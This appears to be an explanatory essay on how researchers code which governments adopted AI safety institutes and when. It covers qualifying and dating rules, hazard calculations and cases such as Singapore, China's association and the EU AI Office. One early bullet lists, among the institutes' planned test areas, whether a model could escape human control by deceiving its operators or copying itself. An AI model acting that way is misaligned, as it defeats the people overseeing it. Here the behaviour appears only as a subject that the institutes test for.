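# Coding rules for what counts as a country adopting an AI safety institute

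## AI safety institutes and what a study of their spread counts

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and researches the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and governments are still founding them. On 8 June 2026, Germany formally decided to set one up, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). To explain why the idea spread, a researcher needs a list of the governments that adopted it and a date for each, but existing lists differ on both.

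The British founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sets out three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it can go wrong. The plan was to begin with four areas:

- whether a model helps people do harm, for example with cybercrime or biological weapons
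- what it does to society, through bias or persuasion for instance
- how easily an attacker can break its safeguards
- whether it could escape human control, say by deceiving its operators or copying itself

The institute has since become the AI Security Institute. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

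Other governments varied the design. The US Department of Commerce put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and gave it a larger role in standards (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese bodies and found that all three were technical institutions within government, had mandates confined to the safety of advanced AI, and lacked regulatory powers. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, sorted the work governments had planned for their institutes into nine functions. Most governments planned to concentrate on the same seven, which range from technical research and testing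 to promoting safety guidelines abroad, and only the European Union's body was also meant to enforce the law.

In the usual account, Britain and the United States presented their institutes around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), declaring their ambition to build an international network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. TIME's coverage of that meeting gave the same order, reporting that Britain and the United States went first and "other countries followed suit".

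### How a diffusion study works

To say that a country followed suit is to claim that it acted after another country and because of it. Political scientists test such causal claims with diffusion studies. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, say that a policy diffuses when one government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". The handbook chapter *Transnational diffusion* reports a consensus on the core of that definition, that diffusion results from interdependence.

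The rival account, and the null hypothesis in this research, is that each government decided on its own. This is plausible here because every government experienced the release of ChatGPT, which the technology secretary Michelle Donelan called "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the British founding document. A dozen governments could have set up similar institutions within a year or two without paying attention to one another. Simmons and colleagues accept that common shocks of this kind affect policy. They think a diffusion researcher has to show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict when governments adopt.

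The researcher lists the governments that might adopt the policy and records whether each one has adopted it and, if so, when. The cumulative count over time is the adoption curve. Simmons and colleagues describe its classic shape as an S, with a few hesitant early adopters, then a rapid climb, then a levelling off. The shape alone proves little, since independent governments reacting to one shock at different speeds can also produce it. The researcher therefore fits a statistical model that relates each government's adoption to its own circumstances and to earlier adoptions.

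Two terms from that last step recur throughout this subject. The *risk set* is the group of governments that could adopt in a given period and have not yet done so. The *hazard* is the probability that a government adopts in a period, given that it has not adopted before. If T is the period in which government i adopts, then

h_i(t) = Pr(T_i = t | T_i ≥ t).

Suppose the list consists of the eleven governments that endorsed the Seoul Statement, the period is a month, and each adoption has its usual date. In November 2023 all eleven are in the risk set. Britain and the United States adopt that month, so a crude estimate of the hazard is 2/11, or about 18 per cent. They then leave the risk set. Nobody adopts in December or January. In February 2024 Japan adopts, with nine governments still at risk, so the estimate is 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

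The British and American cases in this example are *tied adoptions*, meaning that they fall in the same period and the data do not show which came first. A researcher who dates adoptions by month cannot use the British decision to explain the American one, or the reverse. Dating them by day would break the tie, but only if the dates are accurate to the day.

### Four reasons to adopt what others have adopted

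Finding that governments respond to each other doesn't explain why they do. Researchers usually distinguish four diffusion mechanisms. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) is an accessible introduction to them. It tracks three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

*Learning* means adopting a policy because it has worked elsewhere. For example, a city council might ban smoking in restaurants after seeing that smoking has fallen in a city with a ban and that the restaurants there are still full. *Competition* means adopting or not adopting a policy because of how a neighbour's policy affects the local economy. A council may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town.

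*Emulation*, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means copying a government in order to resemble it, whatever the policy achieves. In their example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone get burned is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

*Coercion* means that a more powerful actor changes the consequences of refusing. American states lowered speed limits and raised drinking ages under the threat of losing federal highway money. Simmons and colleagues add that pressure between countries can range from military force and loan conditions to control over information or expertise.

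Any of the four mechanisms could explain why a government set up an AI safety institute. It may have judged that British testing was useful, feared that others would write the technical standards, wanted to be seen among the leading AI powers, or given way to a stronger ally. The mechanisms are hard to tell apart because all four usually lead to the same prediction, that a government is more likely to adopt once its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden separated them by asking whose earlier adoption mattered. They treated broad adoption by other cities in the same state as an opportunity to learn, and adoption by the nearest bigger city as an occasion to imitate. For coercion, they looked at state laws, which can make a city's own ban redundant or forbid it. They found evidence for all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and larger cities were better at learning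 and less inclined to imitate.

Each of those tests depends on knowing who had already adopted at a given time, and the finding about imitation also depends on how long ago they did so. A few doubtful dates will probably do little harm in a study of 675 cities, but in a study of eleven governments a single doubtful date affects 9 per cent of the cases. Research on the diffusion of AI policy is under way at Cambridge, where the Bennett School's project *The politics of AI governance* is examining how AI policies spread across countries and how the traits of policies and countries shape that process.

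### One body, two dates

Published dates for Singapore's AI safety institute differ by nearly two years. A comparative table in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations in September 2024, gives 1 June 2022. No government had announced an AI safety institute by then, and Britain did not do so for almost another seventeen months. Most accounts put Singapore in 2024. Nanyang Technological University, which hosts the institute, gives the date as 22 May 2024 in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). A UK government press release from 21 May already counts Singapore among the countries that had launched institutes, and CSIS gives a looser date of "early 2024".

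Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre instead of building a new institute, and 1 June 2022 is the day that centre opened, according to IMDA's *Digital Trust Centre*, a page from the government agency that helps to fund it. The think tank lists the date under "Executive Leader Appointments", which does not describe the opening of a centre, and this mismatch explains part of the discrepancy. But the centre's remit included ways to evaluate whether AI systems are trustworthy from the beginning, so a coder (the person who turns events into entries in a dataset) who cares about what a body does rather than what its government calls it could defend a date well before May 2024.

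The two dates are nearly two years apart, longer than the roughly thirteen months between Britain's first announcement and the first meeting of the network. With the 2022 date, Singapore is the first adopter and cannot have learned from, competed with or copied any other country on the list. It also leaves the risk set before the others adopt, which raises the crude hazard for November 2023 from 2/11 to 2/10. With the 2024 date, Singapore acts after Britain, the United States and Japan and one day after the Seoul Statement, so any of the four mechanisms could explain its adoption.

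### The qualifying rule and the dating rule

An entry such as "Singapore, June 2022" depends on two decisions. The coder uses a *qualifying rule* to decide whether a body counts as an AI safety institute, and a *dating rule* to decide which event in its history counts as the adoption. The two decisions are easy to confuse because a finished table shows only a country and a date.

In 2024, counts of AI safety institutes already used different rules for what qualified. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists five countries that had established one: the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore. The Centre for Future Generations covered six bodies. It left out Canada for lack of detail and included France and the European Union, although it also argued that the EU's AI Office is not really an AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues counted seven "AISI-like"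 institutions, including Canada's, but put only three in their first wave. All three counts were made within a few months of each other from much the same facts, and Araujo and colleagues took most of their overview table from the Centre for Future Generations.

For the dating rule there are five main candidates:

- The announcement, when a government says in public that it will have an institute. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), Donelan gave 26 October 2023 as the day the Prime Minister announced the British one.
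- The legal act, meaning the law, decree or other formal decision that creates the body or assigns it the role. Germany's decision of June 2026 is a possible example.
- The start of work, when the body has the people and the means to do its job. CSIS notes that the American institute, announced in November 2023, became operational only in early 2024.
- Entry into the international network. Because the founding members entered as a group, this standard produces ties almost by construction.
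- The performance of the same function, under whatever name. For Britain this points back to the taskforce that became the institute, which the government had announced in April 2023.

Mixing these standards can change which country came first. Britain announced its institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the United States announced its own on 1 November. But the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gives the launch date as 2 November, so a coder who uses the launch date for Britain and the announcement date for the United States will put the United States first by a day. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures on digital policy, lists the American institute under *Announced establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI)*, dated 1 November 2023, and the British one under *Established AI Safety Institute*, dated 2 November.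 Each entry is accurate about the event it describes, but it would be a mistake to sort the two by date and treat the result as the order of adoption.

The rule for which bodies count and the rule for dating adoption are not entirely independent. A coder who requires the official title of AI safety institute cannot date Singapore's adoption before May 2024. A coder who counts any state body that does the work of an institute has to check what the British taskforce was doing in the summer of 2023 and decide whether an October date is too late.

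## Which bodies qualify as an AI safety institute

In the autumn of 2024, a coder using public information could have counted three, five, seven or ten adopters, depending on the kind of qualifying rule. Under a rule by *name*, a body qualifies if its official title is AI safety institute. Under a rule by *features*, it qualifies if it has certain properties, such as a place inside government. Under a rule by *function*, it qualifies if it does the work of an AI safety institute, whatever its title or legal form. Under a rule by *recognition*, it qualifies if its own government or the foreign governments it deals with treat it as an AI safety institute.

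The name is the easiest of these to check, and coders will seldom disagree about it. In autumn 2024, coding by name produced the five countries on the OECD site's list. But governments choose titles for their own reasons. Araujo and colleagues point to environmental policy, where Brazil has a Ministry of the Environment and Climate Change, the United States an Environmental Protection Agency and France a Ministry for the Ecological Transition. A study of environmental policy would still include the United States, even though it has an agency rather than a ministry. A rule based on names also fails when a government renames its institute, as Britain and the United States did in 2025.

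Recognition by other governments gave the longest list. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, names ten initial members of the international network: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Membership did not require an institute, since the US Commerce Department had said that each member would send experts from its institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". CSIS reports that Italy and Germany had endorsed the Seoul Statement and were potential members, but in September 2024 the US government confirmed that the last place would go to Kenya. None of the three counts of institutes made that year included Kenya. Recognition depends on diplomatic choices as well as institutions, so a government can gain or lose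 it without changing its own institutions.

### Three institutes or seven

The main published attempt at a rule that identifies these institutes by their features is the October 2024 study by Araujo, Fort and Guest. They wanted a definition because governments planning an institute might confuse the different models, and because the network needed membership criteria that outsiders would not find unfair. They chose not to examine why the institutes had emerged.

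According to the study's summary, three features distinguish the first wave of institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. They do technical work within government, have a narrow safety mandate and lack regulatory powers. Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry.

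The first-wave institutes also share three functions. *Research* is mostly empirical work on testing models and making them safer, and includes the British institute's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Standards* covers guidelines for companies and other governments, such as the American institute's 2024 draft on managing the risk of misuse. *Cooperation* includes agreements with companies and foreign institutes, and the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain led. Evaluations contribute to all three functions, because a test can yield a research finding, form the basis of a standard and give two institutes results to share.

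The study then sets the first wave beside four other bodies. Its overview, as of October 2024, looked like this:

| Jurisdiction | Body | Main work | Funding | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 | First wave |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing and setting standards | $10 million for 2024/25 | First wave |
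| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing standards | Unclear | First wave |
| European Union | AI Office | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up | Same period, but distinct |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million to set up in 2022 | Potentially similar to first wave |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million | Potentially similar to first wave |
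| France | AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear | Potentially a new trend |

Araujo and colleagues give three reasons for including bodies without the official name. Other analysts already grouped them with the institutes because of their similar purposes and histories. Their own governments sometimes described them as AI safety institutes. They also filled that role internationally; the study expected the EU's AI Office and Singapore's centre to represent their jurisdictions at the network's first meeting. These reasons are mostly about how others treat the bodies, so the study counts three adopters under a rule based on features and seven under something close to a rule based on recognition.

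Four bodies fall outside the first wave, for different reasons. The EU's office is excluded because it regulates, which conflicts with a stated feature of the first wave. France's centre concentrates on evaluations, but French policy gave innovation a higher priority than safety. The study lacked enough information to judge Singapore and Canada. Coding those two as "no" would treat a lack of public information in August 2024 as a difference in policy. Coding them as "unknown" gives a strict count of at least three and at most five.

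Even the strict features are less fixed in the main text than in the summary. The main text gives the fundamental characteristics as a focus on safety, a place in government and technical expertise. It lists regulatory powers among the traits "relatively incompatible" with the first wave, along with complex bureaucracy and responsibility for everything to do with AI. An institute that acquired regulatory powers would therefore stop being an institute of this kind under the summary's wording, but would only be an unusual one under the main text's.

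Using the first wave in a diffusion study raises a more serious problem. Araujo and colleagues describe its members as "heavily influenced" by the British process that led to the Bletchley summit. If British influence helped to put a body in the group, finding that influence among the members is not evidence of diffusion.

A coding rule can also change when someone summarizes it. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), a summary of the study published the same month, says the study focuses on jurisdictions that explicitly use the term "AI Safety Institute". Selecting by name would not produce the first wave, because it would include Canada, whose institute had that name but was not in the first wave.

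### Strict definitions and family resemblance

The political scientist Giovanni Sartori described the trade-off between three and seven in a 1970 article, *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*. A concept has an *intension*, the properties something must have for the word to apply, and an *extension*, the things that have them. A researcher climbs Sartori's ladder of abstraction by dropping properties, so that the concept covers more cases, and descends it by adding them. Sartori warned against *conceptual stretching*, which means applying a word to new cases as if they had all the properties it originally required.

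Published definitions of an AI safety institute vary in breadth. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses a broad definition that covers government-backed organisations responsible for reducing AI risks. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* adds that the institutions are technical and focus on the safety of advanced AI. Araujo and colleagues use a still narrower definition, under which an institute must be part of government and have no regulatory powers.

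One word in a description of AI safety institutes can decide whether a body qualifies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) uses the phrase "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". Taken literally, "domestic" excludes the EU. The definition in All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* requires a "specialised entity", which would exclude a general AI laboratory that also tests for safety.

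Sartori's ladder works on the assumption that each property is necessary and that together they are sufficient. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that many ordinary words can't be defined this way. Chess, football and solitaire are all games, but no one feature makes them so. Their features overlap, as the features of family members do. Gary Goertz, in *Social Science Concepts* (2006), treats the two views as different ways of combining the same properties. A case must have all of them under the strict view, but only enough of them under family resemblance.

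In symbols, let n be the number of properties on the list, and let x_k be 1 if a body has property k and 0 if it does not. The body qualifies if

x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n ≥ m.

Under this rule, a body qualifies if it has at least m of n listed properties. Setting m equal to n gives the strict definition, and any lower m gives a family-resemblance definition. The October 2024 study has four such properties: being technical, being governmental, having a mandate confined to advanced AI safety, and having no regulatory powers. At m = 4, only the first wave certainly qualifies. France's centre, run by two public research bodies, lacks only the confined mandate, so it qualifies at m = 3. The EU's office has a broad mandate and regulatory powers, so it has at most two of the four properties and cannot qualify unless m is 2 or lower.

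Goertz points out that when m is fixed, adding a property to a family resemblance definition can only enlarge the set of cases, whereas adding one to a strict definition can only shrink it. Suppose the coder adds a fifth property, taking part in international meetings of institutes, and leaves m at 3. The EU's office could now qualify without having changed, even though the definition looks more demanding.

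A diffusion study assumes that governments adopted the same thing, so it also needs m to be more than half of n. Otherwise, two bodies can qualify without sharing any property. If two of four properties are enough, for example, one body might be technical and free of regulatory powers while the other is governmental and has the right mandate. Requiring more than half of these four properties excludes the EU's office.

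The right definition depends on what the researcher wants to explain. To find out whether governments copied the British design, a coder needs a definition strict enough to identify that design. If the researcher is instead studying how state capacity to test AI spread, the coder needs a way to recognise bodies that do such testing, and their form matters much less.

### A checklist for function

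A country can have an AI safety institution without doing safety testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It found most of the countries relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

Under a rule that required published test results, only Britain would have counted as an adopter in October 2024. According to Araujo and colleagues, Britain's was the only institute in the first wave that had published significant work on concrete evaluations by then. The American institute had detailed plans and agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and there were some signs that it was testing, but it had published no account of the tests. Japan's institute had announced that it would not do research and development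 itself.

A scored checklist can register these differences without reducing everything to yes or no. Four criteria cover most of what people mean by the function, and each can take a score from 0 to 2:

- State control: 2 if the body is part of government, 1 if the government funds or publicly backs it but others run it, 0 if there is no documented tie.
- Technical staff: 2 if it has its own, 1 if it relies on people from other organisations, 0 if it has none.
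- Evaluation of advanced models: 2 if it tests them itself, 1 if it only designs or reviews test methods, 0 if it does neither.
- Published output: 2 for results of its own tests, 1 for technical guidance or methods, 0 for nothing technical.

Britain's institute fully qualified as of October 2024. It was part of a ministry and had dozens of researchers. It had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, show expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act autonomously, and whether their safeguards were weak. It had also published results and released its testing software, Inspect. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) still lists model evaluation among the institute's main tasks.

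Japan's institute gets 2 for state control. It also gets 2 for staff, because Araujo and colleagues describe the whole first wave of institutes as centred on technical professionals, though they give no figures for Japan. It gets 1 for its role of examining evaluation methods and creating standards, and another 1 for its output, which included a document matching Japan's AI guidelines for business to the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

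The Shanghai AI Laboratory appears on none of the usual lists of institutes. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, published in October 2024 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as a government-backed research institution, which earns it 1 for state control and 2 for staff. Its SALAD-Bench tests whether language models will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, among other risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the laboratory published an analysis of the frontier risks of Chinese and foreign models in July 2025, done partly with Britain's Inspect software. It scores 2 on both remaining criteria.

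| Body | State control | Staff | Evaluation | Output | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, October 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Japanese institute, October 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

How the scores are combined matters as much as the scores themselves. If a body needs a total of at least 7, the Shanghai laboratory qualifies but Japan's official institute does not. If it needs only 6, all three bodies qualify. A coder who follows the strict logic will use each body's lowest score instead, so that a strength in one property cannot make up for the absence of another. If the lowest score must be at least 2, only Britain's institute qualifies.

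The Shanghai laboratory can outrank Japan's institute, which many readers will see as a flaw in the test. The difference in dates explains part of this, because Japan's institute had existed for only eight months. But the checklist also leaves out purpose. IAPS notes that the laboratory mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry and that safety is not its stated focus. A coder can deal with this by scoring only bodies with a dedicated safety mandate. That would exclude the Shanghai laboratory, but it might also exclude the French centre.

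The output criterion may underrate institutes that test for weapons risks, because they have good reason to keep some results secret. Coders should record the evidence for each score and treat a lack of published results as missing information if other sources, such as a company's announcement, indicate that the institute ran tests.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) grades seven jurisdictions on whether they have AI governance institutes, giving five a full mark and two a partial one. Partial marks represent doubtful cases more accurately than a yes or no, but a hazard model requires the date when a government leaves the risk set, so the coder still has to choose a cut-off and should rerun the analysis with others.

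### China's association

China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025 during the AI Action Summit. It links eight existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry. Whether CnAISDA counts as an AI safety institute depends on the coding rule more than in any other case.

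An earlier candidate was the Chinese AI Safety Network, which Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced in June 2024. Some analysts treated it as China's institute, but Araujo and colleagues doubted this because they found little government involvement, no Chinese-language website and no clear sign that the projects it advertised were more than work its members would have done anyway. Zeng later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does not count as a national body because it works for the city of Beijing. Singer and colleagues report that several groups seemed to be bidding for the national role in 2024, and that websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Because so many of the names are similar, a coder who relies on a search engine could easily date China's adoption from the wrong organisation.

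The association's own side describes it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, established with the support of the Chinese government. This description appears in the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), a Tsinghua news release on the launch, and in Fu's *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025). Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, which gives the statement some weight, but her article is an opinion piece, not a government decision.

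The association's legal standing is harder to establish. DigiChina found no clear indication that it was a formal government office, though some members sit under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, had publicly confirmed the government's backing, though the exact relationship remained ambiguous. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists universities, research institutions and think tanks as the founders and says that the association represents China. These sources are good evidence that the state approves of the association, but weak evidence that the state runs it.

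The case against counting the Chinese body rests on what it does. Its main function was to represent China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues found that it had no separate staff, research teams or budget, at a time when Britain's institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. It scores 2 on the checklist, which is below any sensible threshold. It gets 1 for state backing and 1 for the experts its members lend it. It gets 0 for evaluation because it did not test models itself, and 0 for output because the six-point initiative it presented in Paris and the company safety commitments reissued under its name in July 2025 are not technical work.

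The association's score changes greatly, to 7, if the coder includes its members' staff, tests and publications. That is one point more than Japan's institute. Among the members, the Shanghai laboratory tests models for dangerous capabilities, and CAICT runs an evaluation platform called Fangsheng. Canada, France and India also spread the role across existing organisations. A coder who credits France's institute with the work of its member laboratories has to do the same for China's association, or else score all four countries only on what the central body does.

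There are other reasons to count the association as an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues observe that its focus on catastrophic risks is closer to that of the earliest institutes than many newer institutes' focus is. Neither France nor India discussed the possibility of losing control of advanced AI when they announced their institutes. Some outside observers now call the association an AI safety institute without qualification. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, calls it "China's own AI safety institute".

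Diffusion researchers have another reason to include the association. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. Emulation would produce organisations like this, founded so that a country has a counterpart to send to meetings, and a rule that requires actual testing would exclude them. For a study of whether the idea of an institute spread, China belongs on the list from February 2025, with a note that the evidence is its own representatives' description of the association and the state's endorsement.

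A study of testing capacity should date when China began doing an institute's work, not when it formed the association. By October 2024, IAPS had identified five government-linked Chinese bodies doing parts of that work. CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory were evaluating models, a committee of the national standards body was writing safety standards, and two research institutes were handling much of the international contact. On that evidence, China had the functions of an institute at least four months before it had the association, though no single organisation performed all of them.

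## The EU AI Office and existing agencies given the role

Some governments that wanted an AI safety institute gave the role to other organisations instead of creating one. Singapore gave it to an existing research centre, France and India spread it across several organisations, and the European Union gave it to the office that enforces its AI law. In these cases, the coder has to decide which body to code before assigning a date.

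| Institutional form | Cases | What the coder must decide |
|---|---|---|
| New unit inside an existing host | Britain, United States, Japan | Whether the host's age, staff and powers belong to the unit |
| Existing body that receives the role | Singapore | Whether adoption dates from the body's founding or its designation, and what changed in its work |
| Joint arrangement of several bodies | France, India, China | Whether to score the arrangement or its members, and how many members must be at work |
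| Regulator that also does an institute's work | European Union | Whether its powers disqualify it, and whether to code the whole office or only its safety unit |

New units within existing agencies are the easiest to code. The American institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was founded in 1901, but the host's age doesn't affect the adoption date because the institute was created later. The same principle should settle the other cases, but it is often unclear which part is the host and which is the institute.

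### The AI Office from decision to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office inside an existing department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on the EU's AI Act on 8 December 2023, and the Commission wanted to prepare for the law before its formal adoption. The decision came before the Act was enacted, although Araujo and colleagues place the office's launch afterward.

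The Commission gave the office both scientific and regulatory work. The office was to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, and to watch for unforeseen risks. It was also to investigate breaches of the AI Act, encourage codes of practice and promote the use of AI in the European economy. The Commission planned to staff it with officials already in DG CONNECT and to pay for outside staff from an existing programme.

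On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced the AI Office's leaders and new units, one of which deals with AI safety. The changes took effect on 16 June, according to a Commission press release republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Euronews (2024) called the office "a restructuring of an existing unit" and reported that the Commission still had to recruit about 80 of the planned 140 staff, which left about 60 in place. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) identified the predecessor as Department A of DG CONNECT.

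The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can demand documents, run evaluations, require changes and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Under the Act's original timetable, the rules applied from August 2025 and the power to fine from August 2026.

| Date | Event | Possible use in coding |
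|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | The Commission adopts the decision | Legal act |
| 21 February 2024 | The decision takes effect | Legal act, if only acts in force count |
| 21 May 2024 | The EU endorses the Seoul Statement | Recognition as a counterpart of the institutes |
| 16 June 2024 | The new units begin, including the safety unit | Earliest start of work |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Start of the statutory mandate |
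| November 2024 | The network first meets, with the EU as a member | Entry into the network |
| August 2026 | The power to fine applies | Start of full enforcement |

The January date puts the EU before Japan, which set up its institute in February. The date the decision took effect puts the two in the same month, so they tie in monthly data, and the June date puts the EU four months after Japan. The Centre for Future Generations gives two other dates, 29 May in its table and 24 May in its text. The 24 May date matches neither the decision nor the reorganisation.

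### Can a regulator be an AI safety institute?

In the Centre for Future Generations brief, Alex Petropoulos argues that the AI Office "is not an AI Safety Institute". Of the bodies in the brief, it had the broadest scope and was the only one with regulatory powers, and it grew out of an existing structure. Its original purpose was to apply the AI Act, and Petropoulos thinks the Commission gave it an institute's duties only when governments announced the network. An office that regulates companies may also struggle to win their trust. Petropoulos suggests that it might do better to concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution, perhaps a "CERN for AI".

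In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) take the opposite view, without much argument, that the office "acts as the EU's AI safety institute". They treat its legal powers as one of several national differences, like the American institute's place in a standards agency.

Araujo and colleagues take an intermediate position. They exclude the office from their first wave because it regulates, but they also point to its safety unit, its emphasis on evaluations and its technical partnerships with institutes abroad.

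Some of Petropoulos's reasons are weak. Singapore also repurposed an existing body, and Petropoulos doesn't deny that Singapore has an institute. The office's evaluation work also didn't originate with the network. In January 2024, four months before the Seoul summit, the Commission had already put model evaluation first on its list of the office's tasks under the AI Act. Petropoulos is right, though, that this work served the AI Act from the start. The office's slow hiring, which the brief also criticizes, affects when it began work but not what kind of body it is.

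The EU AI Office's regulatory powers set it apart from the British and American institutes, but how much this matters depends on whether the coder assesses the whole office or only its AI safety unit. Legally, the powers belong to the European Commission, and the office investigates, evaluates and helps prepare the Commission's decisions. Britain's institute also belongs to a ministry that prepares legislation, and the American institute to a department that enforces export controls. Coders ignore those powers because they code the institute, not its host. If they treat the EU the same way, the candidate is the AI safety unit, which has a much narrower job than the office.

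This comparison is limited because the Commission's decision listed evaluations under the same task as investigating possible breaches. A company that gives the EU's evaluators access to a model is therefore dealing with its regulator, whereas the British institute has no enforcement cases to support. But regulatory power can make testing easier. According to the OECD site's *AI Safety Institutes*, the AI Office has legal guarantees of comprehensive access to models, which other jurisdictions do not always provide.

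The EU therefore belongs on a list of governments that have given a public body the job of testing advanced AI, with work starting in June 2024 at the earliest. It fits poorly on a list of governments that copied the British design. In its decision, the Commission justified the office by reference to the AI Act, the EU's digital targets and the G7's principles for AI developers, and mentioned neither the British institute nor the Bletchley summit. Araujo and colleagues trace the EU's plans for an AI governance body back to 2021. Mohanty and Bharadwaj nevertheless include the EU in the "Bletchley effect", the run of institutes that followed Britain's, and so credit Britain with an office that the EU had its own reasons to create.

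By 2026, a coder may have to consider EU agencies other than the AI Office. In September, *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI under the AI Act. One short article on a trade site is too little evidence to change a code. But if the report is right, a coder who credits the AI Office with ENISA's tests should also credit national institutes with tests by other agencies of their governments.

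### Counting the EU beside its members

The EU endorsed the Seoul Statement alongside three of its members, France, Germany and Italy, so four of the statement's eleven endorsers overlap.

Published accounts treat the overlap inconsistently. The OECD site's *AI Safety Institutes* describes France, Germany and Italy as having yet to announce a dedicated body, although the EU's office already covered all three. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a French government dossier from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls France's own institute "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe). Taken literally, that is wrong, because Britain already had an institute. If "Europe" means the EU, the phrase implies that the AI Office was not considered an institute of the same kind.

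A coder can choose between three rules. The table applies them to the Seoul signatories in November 2023, when Britain and the United States adopted an institute. Singapore is coded as adopting in 2024, as in the earlier example.

| Rule for the EU | Risk set | Crude hazard | European adopters apart from Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and its members are separate cases | 11 | 2/11, or 18% | The EU, France and Germany |
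| Only states are cases | 10 | 2/10, or 20% | France and Germany |
| The EU is one case and its members are not | 8 | 2/8, or 25% | The EU |

Counting the EU and France separately is not double counting, because they have different bodies and made separate decisions. But the decisions are not independent, because France helps to make EU law, which then applies in France. Modelling the EU as just another neighbour of France will misrepresent this relationship as influence between equals.

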